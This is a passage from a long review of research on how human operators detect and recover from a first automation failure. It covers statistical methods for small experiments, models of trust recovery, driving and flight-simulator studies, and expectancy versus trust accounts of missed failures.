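When different people face the first failure and the later one, Fisher's exact test suits the small numbers. The short session of the Berlin spacecraft experiment is a simple case. Six of the 22 people facing their first wrong diagnosis followed it, and none of the 22 facing their second did. Suppose that earlier experience made no difference, so that the same six people would have made the error in either group. The chance that random assignment put all six in the first group is

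$$\binom{22}{6}\bigg/\binom{44}{6}\approx 0.011,$$

or about 0.02 when one also counts the equally extreme result in the other direction.

The short session's p-value is misleading because that session, which is only half of the data, was chosen after seeing where the errors fell. The p-value for the whole experiment is higher, at about 0.05. Over both sessions, the 95% interval for the difference between first and second failures runs from about 2 to 30 percentage points, so the benefit of an earlier failure could be trivial or very large.

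McNemar's test is the right choice when the same people face both failures. In NASA's runway-incursion experiment, 42 of 60 people missed the first hazard and 30 missed the second. Fisher's test on those totals treats them as 120 different people and gives a p-value of about 0.04. McNemar's test uses only the people whose results changed. Fifteen people missed the first hazard and saw the second, while three did the reverse. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 0.8% of the time.

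Testing the same people twice can also require fewer participants. To detect a fall in the miss rate from 48% to 29%, an experimenter would need 204 people in total with two separate groups. Testing each person twice would take about 105 people if each person's two results were unrelated, and about 60 if only 5% of people caught the first failure and missed the second. The drawback is that everyone meets the second failure later, with more practice and perhaps more suspicion.

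### People who never respond

Researchers who study announced failures, or silent ones with a long time limit, often report how quickly people responded. The average leaves out anyone who never responded, unless the researchers decide how to include them. Leaving them out can hide a first-failure effect or even reverse it.

Suppose ten drivers have ten seconds to respond to a failure. The first time, five respond after 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4 seconds, and the other five do nothing. The second time, the same five take as long as before, and the rest respond after 5, 5.5, 6, 6.5 and 7 seconds.

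| | Responded | Mean of those who responded | Mean, counting non-responders as 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| First failure | 5 of 10 | 3.0 s | 6.5 s |
| Second failure | 10 of 10 | 4.5 s | 4.5 s |

Five drivers did much better the second time and none did worse, yet the usual average makes the drivers look 1.5 seconds slower. This happens because the slow drivers are counted only in the second average.

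Counting non-responders as ten seconds at least gets the direction right, but it depends on where the experimenter set the limit. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends, handles the problem better. It treats a person who has not responded by the end as "censored", meaning that any response would have come later than the last moment of observation. The usual estimate of the share of people who have still not responded at time $t$ is

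$$S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right),$$

where $d_i$ is the number who respond at time $t_i$ and $n_i$ is the number still under observation without a response just before then. In the invented example, $S$ at seven seconds is 50% for the first failure and zero for the second. A log-rank test can compare two such curves if they come from different people. If the same people supply both, the analysis also has to allow for the pairing.

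Mole and colleagues used this approach for silent steering failures. In 14.4% of the trials they analysed, the driver had not taken over when the 15-second trial ended, often because the car was drifting so slowly that there was no hurry. Dropping those trials would have made drivers' responses to mild faults look faster than they were.

Other researchers do drop people who fail to react. *The influence of a color themed HMI on trust and take-over performance* describes an experiment in which an automated car issued four take-over requests. Two people did not react to the first request, three to the second, three to the third and two to the fourth. The researchers left these cases out of every calculation of reaction time. This probably had little effect on the comparison between first and later requests, since the number of missing reactions barely changed. But reaction time was a poor measure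 of success in this experiment, because the car intervened in most of the take-overs while most participants believed they were managing on their own.

Survival analysis is less useful when the time allowed to respond ends in a crash. A driver who has not steered when the car hits an obstacle has failed, and it makes little sense to estimate when they would have steered. The share of drivers who responded in time then matters more than the average response time.

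### What else changes between the first failure and the next

In an ordinary session, later failures come after more time on the task, so declining vigilance can hide a first-failure effect. Practice at the response can exaggerate the effect, because people may respond faster to later failures without being more watchful.

The events may not be equally hard, as with the truck and the plane in NASA's experiment. The simplest remedy is to show half the participants the events in the opposite order. Experimenters cannot always do this, because some failures make no sense early in a session.

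If people never learn that they missed a silent failure, the next failure is in effect another first failure for them, so averaging the results of experiments with and without feedback would make little sense.

The hardest problem is that participants realise what the study is about. After one staged failure, most will guess that the experimenters have planned another. People at work have no such reason to expect a second failure, because nobody scheduled the first. A laboratory could therefore find a clear first-failure effect that comes mostly from suspicion of the experimenters. Asking participants afterwards when they became suspicious helps a little, but after two surprises they may not remember exactly what they expected before. Early participants may also tell friends who take part later, and then even the first failure will not surprise those friends.

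### Designs that separate these explanations

The basic remedy is to keep the final event the same and vary what comes before it. The table describes one possible experiment, with a critical event at minute 50. All participants would practise the response beforehand until they could do it reliably.

| Group | Before minute 50 | Event at minute 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Works by hand | Same event, without automation |
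| No earlier failure | Automation works throughout | First failure |
| Told of earlier failure | Automation fails at minute 10, and the experimenter points it out | Second failure |
| Not told | Automation fails silently at minute 10 | Second failure, if they noticed the first |
| Late start | Works by hand until minute 40, then uses automation | First failure after a ten-minute run |

The difference between the group with no earlier failure and the group told of one measures the first-failure effect, since both groups spend the same time on task. Comparing the two groups that had an earlier failure shows how much feedback matters. The manual group provides the baseline.

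The late-start group tests whether a longer faultless run makes the first failure harder to catch. Its members spend as long in the room as everyone else but see only 10 minutes of reliable automation instead of 50. The Berlin experiment also varied the length of the run, but its longer run meant a longer session. However, the late-start group's 40 minutes of working by hand are also good practice at spotting problems. Another design would leave the automation on for everyone and vary how many events it handles in the 50 minutes. That avoids the difference in practice, but seeing more events may also help people stay alert. If both designs produced the same result, the evidence would be fairly convincing.

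A sixth group could help show how much of the improvement comes from suspicion. Its members would meet an unrelated surprise at minute 10, such as a fault in a different piece of equipment. If they then did as well at minute 50 as people who had seen the automation itself fail, the improvement would come more from expecting tricks than from learning about the automation.

With 102 people per group, the five groups in the table would need 510 participants. That is feasible for a computer task with students, but not for a flight simulator with airline captains. Researchers with a smaller budget could run just the two groups that test the first-failure effect, which would need 204 people.

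### Pooling small experiments

When nobody can recruit enough people for one large experiment, researchers can combine small ones, as Wickens and colleagues did. They used a 10% threshold for significance instead of the usual 5%, because they had few studies and regarded the analysis as exploratory. For the difference between 0.48 and 0.29, Hooey and colleagues give a chi-square statistic of 24.7, which would make chance a very poor explanation. (The journal article attaches almost the same figure to a different comparison, first and later events outside the window, so one of the two may be a slip.)

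A statistic of that size for a 19-point difference implies at least 650 or so events. But the results of pilots in the same study tend to agree, so 650 events are worth fewer than 650 independent observations. If each of 25 studies supplied 26 events, and the correlation between two results from the same study were $\rho$, the chi-square statistic would be too large by a factor of about

$$1+(26-1)\rho.$$

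If the studies' true miss rates typically differ from the average by about 15 percentage points because some events are harder than others, $\rho$ is around 0.1, the corrected statistic is about 7, and the p-value is about 0.008. If they typically differ by 25 points, $\rho$ is around 0.3, the statistic falls to about 2.9, and the p-value rises to 0.09. Both assumptions are plausible, so the pooled result is reasonable evidence for some difference, but much weaker evidence than the published statistic suggests.

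A better method is to calculate the difference between the rates for first and later failures within each study, then average those differences. This would control for differences between studies in the simulator and the type of participant. Few of the flight-simulator studies measured both rates, so this was not possible in 2009.

An average over very different studies can also be hard to interpret. The mean take-over time in the research literature is 2.72 seconds, but *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of take-over times, gives a mean of only 1.14 seconds for another 1,143 cases from four vehicle manufacturers. A designer cannot determine from either figure how long a surprised driver needs, because that depends on the warning, the traffic and what the driver was doing.

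### Minutes in the laboratory and years at work

Most laboratory runs of reliable automation last between a few minutes and an hour, whereas the GPS on the Royal Majesty had worked well for three and a half years. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, which used ten-minute simulated drives, notes that the changes it found might take longer to appear in a real car.

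The short length of experiments could bias the results in either direction. Years of good service could make people much less watchful than half an hour of it does. But an operator with years of experience may learn when a system tends to fail, such as in heavy rain or near a particular airport. Most experiments schedule failures more or less at random, so participants have no such pattern to learn.

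Laboratory participants are also unusually ready for failures. The drivers in Mole and colleagues' simulator knew that a fault was coming in every trial. For a fault that would take the car off the road in two seconds, the researchers' model predicted that about 1.3% of drivers with no other task would fail to keep the car in its lane. Earlier research had estimated that drivers respond about one second later to an unpredictable take-over request if they have not experienced one before. With that extra second, the model predicted that more than 75% of failures on typical rural and motorway bends would end with the car leaving its lane. The one-second estimate comes from announced failures and may be wrong for silent ones. Even so, a first-exposure delay of about a second could largely determine whether a failure ends in an accident.

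Researchers also disagree about whether results from novices apply to trained operators. The main dispute concerns the lumberjack effect, the finding that a higher degree of automation makes failures harder to handle. The meta-analysis behind it combined 18 studies but included little evidence from professionals in realistic settings. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) studied the effect with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. The operators tested the plant's pressure relief system by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. When a valve failed to close, those with more automation did no worse, and on one measure they were more aware of the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

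Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They pointed out that the valve was part of the plant, not the automated aid. The aid kept working, so one would expect it to help operators deal with the fault. This is a serious objection, because the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid itself fails. They also objected to the measure of awareness, which tested whether operators knew which readings were important rather than what the readings were at that moment. And they noted that operators reported more trouble staying involved as the automation increased.

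The experiment also had only eight crews in each condition, which Wickens and colleagues thought might be too few to show a difference. When eight crews each work under two conditions, an experiment has 80% power only if the average difference between conditions is larger than one standard deviation of the crews' individual differences. For a yes-or-no outcome, even eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true failure rate of 31%. A result like this cannot establish that there is no effect. Researchers would need a narrow confidence interval around zero to argue for that, or a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another.

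In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their conclusion. They argued in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that researchers were confused about which failures are suitable for testing predictions like these. The disagreement about the valve stems mainly from that confusion.

The critics are probably right that the nuclear experiment did not test the lumberjack effect properly, but this does not show that the effect holds in control rooms, and they concluded that the question remains open. For first failures, the best evidence from professionals is still Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment, in which qualified air traffic controllers did worse when their aid missed a conflict than when they had no aid. Expertise therefore does not fully protect operators. But miss rates from students are a poor guide to the rates for trained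 crews, who also have procedures, colleagues and separate alarms.

### Checking a first-failure claim

A reader who meets a claim about first failures can test it with a few questions:

- Had the participants already seen this system fail, including during training?
- Did the researchers compare the first failure with a later failure of the same system, at about the same point in the session?
- Did the participants find out about the first failure before they met the next one?
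- Were the two failures equally hard to notice, and had everyone practised the response?
- How many people faced each failure, and how wide is the interval around the difference?
- What did the researchers do with people who never responded?
- How long had the automation worked without fault, and how closely do the participants resemble the operators in the claim?

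## Recovery after the first failure, in studies from 1992 to 2025

What an operator learns from a first failure may wear off before the next one. How fast it wears off depends on what researchers measure: whether the operator detects the next failure, how often they check the automation in the meantime, how much of the work they leave to it (reliance), or how much they say they trust it. These need not change together. For example, a driver might switch the automation back on a minute after a fault but keep watching the road closely.

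Most of the evidence is about trust, because experimenters can ask for a rating after every trial. Detection is much harder to follow over time, because testing it requires staging another failure, which teaches the operator something. Each person's result can show how well they detect a second failure after one interval, but not how that ability changed during the interval.

### Trust in a faulty pump

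In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray studied trust with a simulated pasteurisation plant, which heats a liquid to make it safe to drink. Participants ran two pumps and a heater, and could control each by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) summarises the design. Participants did 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each one. On trials 26 and 40, a pump did not respond accurately. Trust rose slightly while the pump was reliable and dropped sharply after both faults.

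Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings, which Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, reproduce in a report for the US Air Force. With the coefficients multiplied out, trust after trial $t$ is

$$T_t = 0.570\,T_{t-1} - 0.740\,F_t + 0.296\,F_{t-1} + 0.062\,P_t - 0.013\,P_{t-1}.$$

- $T_{t-1}$ is trust after the previous trial. Its coefficient represents trust inertia, since 57% of the old rating carries over.
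- $F_t$ is the size of the fault in the current trial. Lee and Moray coded faults of 15%, 20%, 30% and 35% as 1, 2, 3 and 4, where a 35% fault means that the pump ran about 35% away from its setting. The largest fault therefore costs about three points of trust at once.
- $F_{t-1}$ is the fault in the previous trial. The plus sign does not mean that an old fault makes people trust the pump more. It cancels much of the drop that would otherwise carry over through $T_{t-1}$.
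- $P_t$ and $P_{t-1}$ are the plant's performance in the current and previous trials, as a percentage of the best possible.

Suppose performance has been steady at 80%, which gives a trust rating of 9.1. The largest fault then occurs for one trial, and performance falls to 60%. After that, everything works normally again.

| Trial | Trust |
|---|---|
| Before the fault | 9.1 |
| Fault | 4.9 |
| 1st good trial | 8.2 |
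| 2nd good trial | 8.6 |
| 3rd good trial | 8.8 |
| 4th good trial | 8.9 |
| 5th good trial | 9.0 |

About three-quarters of the lost trust comes back after a single good trial. The remaining gap then shrinks by 43% with each further good trial. According to Raeth and Reising, the model used six-minute intervals, so trust is almost back to normal after half an hour. If the fault continues and performance stays at 80%, the loss of trust grows from 3.0 points on the first trial to 4.1 eventually. This fits Lee's (1992) finding, in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, that the effects of both transient and continuous faults spread over several trials.

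The equation summarizes one experiment and fails under some conditions. When performance stays at 100%, it predicts a trust rating of 11.4 on a ten-point scale.

The equation also has no first-failure effect. A fault of a given size lowers trust by the same number of points on trial 40 as on trial 26, whatever the operator has learned in between. If the first fault lasted one trial, the equation would put trust by trial 39 within about a thousandth of a point of its level without the fault. Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding terms for trials further back did not improve the fit. This is some evidence that the faults had no lasting effect on ratings, but with only two faults per person, such an effect would have been easy to miss. People whose ratings had recovered could still have become better at recognizing a faulty pump.

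### Handing control back

In 1994, Lee and Moray published a second equation, for how much people use the automation. As Raeth and Reising give it, it has the form

$$U_t=\phi\,U_{t-1}+A_1(T_t-C_t)+A_2B+a_t,$$

where $U$ is the share of control left to the automation, $C$ is the operator's confidence in running the plant by hand, $B$ is a standing preference for or against automation, and $a$ is chance. The other letters are weights. In Lee's dissertation, a model of this kind accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three automatic controllers.

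If this is right, reliance can stay low after trust has recovered. An operator who takes over a faulty pump gets practice running it by hand, which may raise self-confidence, $C$. The difference between trust and self-confidence would then be smaller than before, even if trust is back at its old level. The first term adds inertia, because people tend to stay with whichever kind of control they are using.

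That inertia can be dangerous. *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992) examined operators' actions before severe accidents in the simulated plant. Operators switched to manual control when a fault made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic when a disturbance made manual control difficult. The rest continued by hand even when this led to a catastrophic failure.

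High risk may also delay people's return to automation. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a literature review on air traffic management, describes a 1994 study by Riley in which people took longer to turn the automation back on after a failure when the risk was high. Riley suggested to Raeth and Reising that this is reasonable when the operator can do the task by hand. A failure then matters more than a recovery, so one would expect people to turn the automation off quickly but take longer to turn it back on.

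People may also forgive automation more readily than they expect to. The same review covers interviews with four air traffic controllers about proposed tools, and cites as typical the comment that a tool "would never be trustworthy again if it failed". Participants in the pasteurisation experiments did start trusting the pump again, though they had much less at stake than a controller.

Recovery also depends on whether people think a person or a machine made the error. In *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, Ross (2008) had people work with teammates in a simulated search of an office building. After a teammate made an obvious error, participants were less likely to accept its next recommendation if they believed it was a person than if they believed it was a robot. The perfect automation schema predicts the opposite, that people should be harder on the machine.

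### What one error costs

Two faults in 60 trials give only a rough idea of how trust changes. Yang and colleagues collected many more observations by making errors common and asking for a trust rating after every trial. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures and later, in 40 trials, picked which of two pictures they had seen before. Each time, they answered on their own, saw an automated aid's recommendation, answered again, and found out whether their final answer was right. They then rated their trust in the aid on a sliding scale, which the researchers converted to 0–100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

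| First answer | Aid | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

An error lowered trust about three times as much as a correct recommendation restored it. Trust fell most when the aid's bad advice led a person to abandon a right answer. It fell less when people kept their right answer, even though the advice had been just as bad.

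These figures imply a level of reliability at which trust should stay about the same. For someone who is right every time without help, gains and losses balance when the aid's reliability $r$ satisfies

$$1.2r = 3.7(1-r),$$

or at about 76%. For someone who is wrong every time and stays wrong, it is about 72%. Trust should therefore drift down with the 70% aid and up with the other two. The final ratings were 57, 74 and 82 for the three aids, which is at least in the right order.

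Extrapolating to near-perfect automation is risky, but trust would probably recover quickly. If three or four successes make up for one error, the trust rating of an aid that is wrong once in 100 decisions would recover long before the next error. Trust in a cockpit warning that comes on twice a year would take much longer to recover, because recovery depends on the number of successes people see rather than on elapsed time.

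The averages combine each person's first error from the aid with the later ones, so they do not show whether the first had a larger effect. The aid's overall reliability had no significant effect on the size of the changes, which is mild evidence against the idea that people react more strongly to a rare error. But even the best aid made four errors in 40 trials, and the researchers had told everyone that it was imperfect. Nobody in this experiment had a long faultless run, and being asked about trust after every trial probably made people think about the aid's performance more than they otherwise would.

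### Early and late failures

Two systems with the same average reliability can leave people with very different impressions, depending on when the errors occur. Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, a Georgia Tech dissertation, tested this with a simulated agricultural vehicle. Participants did a tracking task by hand while an automated system helped them avoid collisions. The system's errors occurred throughout the session, only in the first half, or only in the second half.

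The more recent the errors were, the less people trusted the system and the less reliable they thought it was. Sanchez also tracked behaviour and found that older adults adjusted to the system's errors as younger adults did, but more slowly. The speed of recovery may therefore depend on the operator as well as the machine. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) also reports that the order of good and bad performance affected trust, in a study of 80 people who searched a grid with the help of automated agents.

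Other researchers have found that early failures damage trust more than late ones. *How Can I Trust You?*, the 2025 driving study by Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, offers a convincing explanation of the conflict. Studies that found late failures worse measured trust with a questionnaire at the end, when people who experienced an early failure had had time to recover. Those that found early failures worse added up changes in trust over the whole session, so an early failure left time for many low ratings, while the session ended before a late one had its full effect.

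Both results can come from the same reaction. Suppose people rate their trust ten times. Their trust starts at 8, falls to 4 after a failure, and then recovers by one point per rating.

| | Ratings | Final rating | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early failure | 8, 8, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 70 |
| Late failure | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 4, 5 | 5 | 73 |

The early and late failures each lowered trust by four points, but the late one looks worse when judged by the final rating, and the early one looks worse when judged by the sum of the ratings. The 2025 study used a better measure, the change in trust from just before the failure to just after it.

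### A car that swerved twice

The 40 participants in *How Can I Trust You?* had little or no experience of automated driving. They each made three simulated motorway drives of about 15 minutes in a car with conditional automation, which lets drivers do other things but may require them to take over. They could watch YouTube on a tablet but remained responsible for safety. Eight times per drive, the researchers asked them to rate their trust in the system at that moment from 1 to 7. Eye-tracking glasses recorded how much they looked at the video and at the driving task.

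The first drive was sunny and uneventful. In the second, it rained heavily, the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and half of the participants' payment supposedly depended on how well they drove, though everyone received the full amount. Average trust fell from 5.7 on the first drive to 3.8 on the second. Manual takeovers rose from 1.3 to 3.3 per driver, and the share of time drivers spent looking at the video fell from 42% to 27%. The researchers attributed these differences to risk. But the swerves were also a sign that the automation was working less well, so the comparison does not separate the effects of risk and worse automation.

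The failures came in the third drive, when the car twice swerved strongly into the next lane for about 20 seconds. The first swerve came early for half of the drivers, after 4 km of the 33 km route, and late for the other half, after 22 km. Trust fell by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one. This difference was not significant, but with 20 people in each group the estimate was imprecise. A 95% interval runs from trust falling 12 percentage points less after late failures than after early ones to falling 19 points more.

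The late group's faultless run in that drive also lasted only about ten minutes. The strong swerve was the first serious failure for everyone, but all of the drivers had already spent half an hour with similar automation and seen the slight swerves. However, the researchers had told them that each drive used a different version of the system.

In the group whose car failed early, trust dropped immediately after the first swerve. It was already rising again ten seconds after the second swerve ended, kept rising over the next few ratings, and recovered fully. This early rise suggests that the second swerve damaged trust less than the first, though the researchers did not test this directly.

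The researchers expected monitoring to mirror trust, rising sharply when the car failed and declining slowly afterwards. Drivers did look at the driving task more when the car failed. But they went back to the video just as quickly, while their trust was still recovering, and by the end of the drive they were monitoring no more than at the start.

The researchers averaged monitoring over one-minute periods, and at motorway speed the second swerve came only a little over two minutes after the first, so the data cannot show an undisturbed decline from a single failure. The analysis also included only 19 drivers, too few to show that the rise and fall were equally fast. The researchers were unsure whether monitoring behaves differently from trust.

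Still, the result is the reverse of the one in the Berlin spacecraft simulator, where trust ratings recovered but people who had met an early wrong diagnosis went on checking more. A likely reason is that checking was easier in Berlin, where it took a few clicks and the instructions required it. In the car, people had to stop watching a video they were allowed to watch. The swerve also ended by itself, like the lane drift on the Volvo test track, so drivers may have learned that the car would correct itself.

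Trust ratings can therefore be a poor guide to how closely people are watching automation in the minutes after a failure. Trust can be low when checking is back to normal, or normal when checking is still high. Averaged over people or conditions, though, lower trust goes with more monitoring. *Trust in automation. Part II*, a 1996 paper by Muir and Moray on another simulated process, found that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more, and Lee found that they monitored untrusted automation more often.

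### Whether the lesson lasts and spreads

The pasteurisation equation and the driving study mainly concern attitudes and behaviour between failures, so neither can settle whether people become worse at detecting failures as a new faultless run goes on. If detection depended only on where people look, the driving result would suggest that the benefit of a first failure disappears within minutes. But someone who has seen one swerve may recognise the next one sooner, even without watching the road more closely.

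In the Berlin experiment, people received a second wrong diagnosis after either five or 20 correct ones. The experiment produced too few errors to show whether vigilance fades. An exact test comparing the two conditions gives a p-value of about 0.49.

Other results on second failures are even less informative about how long the benefit lasts. In NASA's repeated runway incursions, the second hazard came on the next landing, after a pointed question, and in Rovira and colleagues' battlefield task, the aid's errors were only a few decisions apart. The missing experiment would have people face the same second failure after, say, ten minutes, a day or a month of reliable operation. Without it, there is little basis for deciding how often operators should repeat training with staged failures.

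Better evidence exists on whether vigilance carries over to a different kind of failure, and most of it suggests that vigilance does not. Practice with missed faults in the Berlin simulator did not visibly help people with the next kind of failure, and neither did the lane drift on the Volvo test track.

Distrust seems to spread more easily, at least within a single device. Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence reduced trust, and that distrust of one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to other components or systems. In Ross's simulation, however, working with one unreliable teammate changed how much people trusted and relied on another. The simulated teammates did the same kind of job side by side, which may have made them harder to judge separately.

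If one failure makes an operator distrust the whole machine, that distrust might not help them catch a new kind of failure. They may check the machine more often but still look for the fault that occurred last time. To test this, researchers would have to measure trust in each function, record which information people check, and then stage a failure of a function that has always worked.

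## Expectation, trust and other explanations of the missed first failure

Researchers have used both trust and expectation to explain missed first failures. On the trust account, people check too little because they believe the automation will do its job. On the expectancy account, people look where they think something is likely to happen, and after a long faultless run a failure does not seem likely anywhere. The two accounts are distinct because an operator may distrust the whole machine after a failure without changing their idea of where the next one will appear.

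People could also miss a failure, or not respond to it, for reasons that have little to do with expectation or trust. Their attention may have faded during a long watch. They may have seen the evidence without understanding it, or noticed the failure and not known how to respond.

### Expectancy and where people look

Wickens and colleagues turned the expectancy account into a computer model called N-SEEV and compared it with the miss rates from their pooled flight-simulator studies. The letters stand for noticing, salience, effort, expectancy and value. The model moves a simulated eye around a cockpit, settling on a spot twice a second. In simplified form, the pull of each area on the eye is a weighted sum,

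$$\text{pull}=s\,S-f\,E+x\,X+v\,V,$$

where the lower-case letters are weights.

- $S$ is salience, or how much the area stands out from its background.
- $E$ is effort, which grows with the distance the eye has to move.
- $X$ is expectancy, or how often something changes there.
- $V$ is value, the priority of the task that the area serves multiplied by the area's relevance to that task.

Pilots keep looking back at the attitude indicator, which shows pitch and roll, because it changes constantly and they need it to fly. This part of the model accounted for more than 90% of the variation in how long pilots looked at different areas in studies of light aircraft, and for 75% in a Boeing 747 simulator.

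To predict misses, the researchers made an event appear in the simulated cockpit or outside the window and counted it as missed if the eye did not land on it within 7.5 seconds. They repeated each run 1,000 times to get a miss rate. On a scale from 0 to 1, they set expectancy to 0 for a first event and 0.2 for a later one. A simulated pilot can still notice an event with zero expectancy, because the eye moves to the window for other reasons and may land on the event by chance.

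In a cruder calculation, pilots make two fixations a second, or 15 in 7.5 seconds, and each fixation has the same independent chance $p$ of landing on the event. The miss rate is then $(1-p)^{15}$. The observed miss rates outside the window were 50% for first events and 23% for later ones, which correspond to $p$ of about 4.5% and 9.3%. On these assumptions, looking at the right place about twice as often would cut pilots' misses by more than half.

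Wickens and colleagues tested the model on six conditions in three pairs: first and later events outside the window, later events outside and inside the cockpit, and first outside events with and without a highway-in-the-sky display. Predicted and observed miss rates correlated at 0.73. All six predictions were within 14 percentage points of the observed rate, and four were within 7.

This is encouraging, but it rests on only six points. A 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.2 to 0.97, and it should be wider, because the 23% for later outside events seems to appear in two of the three pairs. The researchers say they had no firm basis for the 7.5-second limit, except that it gave the best fit to an earlier experiment on cockpit indicators and the best correlation with the pooled miss rates themselves. The pooled studies were therefore not a fully independent test. In the cruder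 calculation, raising the limit from 7.5 to 10 seconds would lower the two miss rates from 50% and 23% to about 40% and 14%.

The model did worst on the comparison that matters most here, between first and later events. The observed gap was 27 points, 2.7 times the predicted gap, so the model must have predicted about 10 points.

Wickens and colleagues offer two explanations. The highway-in-the-sky display may have inflated the observed gap, or a first failure may differ in kind from later ones, so that going from "this can't happen" to "this could happen" has a bigger effect than any later increase in expectancy. They mention prospect theory, a psychological theory of choice under risk, which does not treat very small probabilities linearly.

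The display alone may explain the gap. Without the flights that used it, the gap shrinks to about 10 points, as the model predicted, or to only three in the conference version of the analysis. The pooled data therefore give little reason to think that first failures are a special kind of failure.

Expectancy also has a fairly modest effect in this model compared with competition for attention. In a forecast of the effects of new cockpit procedures, the model predicted that a pilot who had to monitor a traffic display would miss 52% of first outside events. Adding the mental demands of an engine failure raised this to 83%, an increase three times the size of the predicted expectancy effect.

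### What one failure should teach

How much should a single failure change what a person expects? Suppose someone starts with no idea how often a system fails and treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After $k$ failures in $n$ trials, the failure rate this person should expect is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2},$$

which is Laplace's rule of succession again. After 98 faultless trials it gives 1/100, or 1%. If the system then fails, the estimate rises to 2/101, or about 2%. The estimate has doubled, but this person still expects only about one failure in the next 50 trials, and has little reason to start watching like a hawk.

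A large jump in detection after one failure would therefore need another explanation. The person may have treated failure as practically impossible. Someone who thinks that most machines are perfect and a few are bad might start out about 87% sure that a machine's failure rate is below one in a million, while allowing for much higher rates (a beta distribution with parameters 0.01 and 1). After 98 faultless trials, they expect a failure rate of about 0.01%. One failure raises it to 1%, a hundredfold increase, because it shows that this machine is not one of the perfect ones.

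Alternatively, something besides the estimated frequency of failure may have changed. The person may have learned what a failure looks like, or that the automation can fail without a warning. They may also have concluded that something has broken and will stay broken.

The Berlin spacecraft experiment with silent failures gives a rough test. Participants who had received only a warning about the aid had apparently seen it handle 19 faults correctly, including those in training, before it first missed one. By the second silent failure, they had seen 21 successes and one failure. For a learner who only counts successes and failures, the expected failure rate would rise from about 5% to 8%. The share of participants who overlooked the failure fell from 80% the first time to 22% the second. The groups were tiny, but an increase of three percentage points seems too small to explain that drop.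 The participants had probably learned something about how the aid fails, rather than how often.

The counting explanation fits the other Berlin experiment somewhat better. In that experiment, people received a wrong diagnosis after either five or 20 correct ones. An earlier failure raises the counting learner's estimated chance of a wrong diagnosis from 14% to 25% in the short session, but only from 4.5% to 8.7% in the long one, and an earlier failure did seem to help people more in the short session. But the learner should also follow a first wrong diagnosis more readily after 20 correct ones than after five. People followed it less often after 20, though the numbers are small enough for this to be chance.

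People may also learn without estimating any rate. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) presents a computer model in which a network of simple units learns by adjusting the connections between them. The model reproduces the basic complacency effect and the finding that people monitor worse when reliability is constant than when it varies. It also reproduces the benefit of handing control back to the operator from time to time. A gradual learning process could therefore account for these results, but all of them were already known, and matching known results is a weaker test than predicting new ones.

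### The trust account

According to the trust account, experience with automation affects how much people check it by changing how much they trust it. Reliable performance raises trust, and people who trust the automation check it less, so they miss its first failure. If they do notice the failure, they trust the automation less and check it more, which helps them catch the next one. As trust recovers, checking should fall and misses should become common again.

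Some evidence fits the early part of this chain. Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025), in *Automation to Autonomy*, had 75 people do a tracking task by hand while monitoring a system with the help of a signalling aid. Over three sessions, people's trust in the aid's performance rose and they looked at the monitored system less. Calling the aid "autonomy" instead of "automation" did not change this pattern.

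However, the aid was right only 70% of the time, so participants had seen it fail repeatedly and still looked less and less. If failures make people watch more closely, the effect was too weak or too brief to stop the decline. Two trends over the same sessions also do not show that one caused the other, since people need fewer looks as they get better at reading a display, whether or not they trust the aid.

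Yamani's *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* describes an experiment by Jackson and others that comes closer to testing the link itself. It compared a perfect aid with aids that were 70% reliable, some of which erred mostly by raising false alarms and others by missing events. The researchers measured how often people agreed with the aid when it gave a signal (compliance) and when it gave none (reliance). A person complies with a smoke detector by leaving the building when it sounds, and relies on it by staying when it is silent.

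False alarms and misses lowered trust by similar amounts, but false alarms reduced compliance more, while misses reduced reliance more. If people had acted only on a general feeling of trust, similar losses of trust should have produced similar changes in behaviour. In the statistical analysis, changes in trust helped to explain the effect of errors on compliance but not on reliance. This is a problem for the trust account, because a person who misses a silent failure has relied on the automation in this sense. But errors on about 30% of trials are very different from a first failure after years of good service, and Yamani notes that such error rates are unrealistically high.

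Some experiments have found a link between rated trust and monitoring, but it is not strong or consistent. Bailey and Scerbo found that more trusting people monitored worse, whereas Griffiths and colleagues found that people resolved more of the conflicts that the automation had missed when they trusted it more than they usually did. Trust ratings taken after the failure, like those in the near-perfect automation experiment by Foroughi and colleagues, are even harder to interpret, because missing the failure can itself raise trust.

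### When it makes sense not to look

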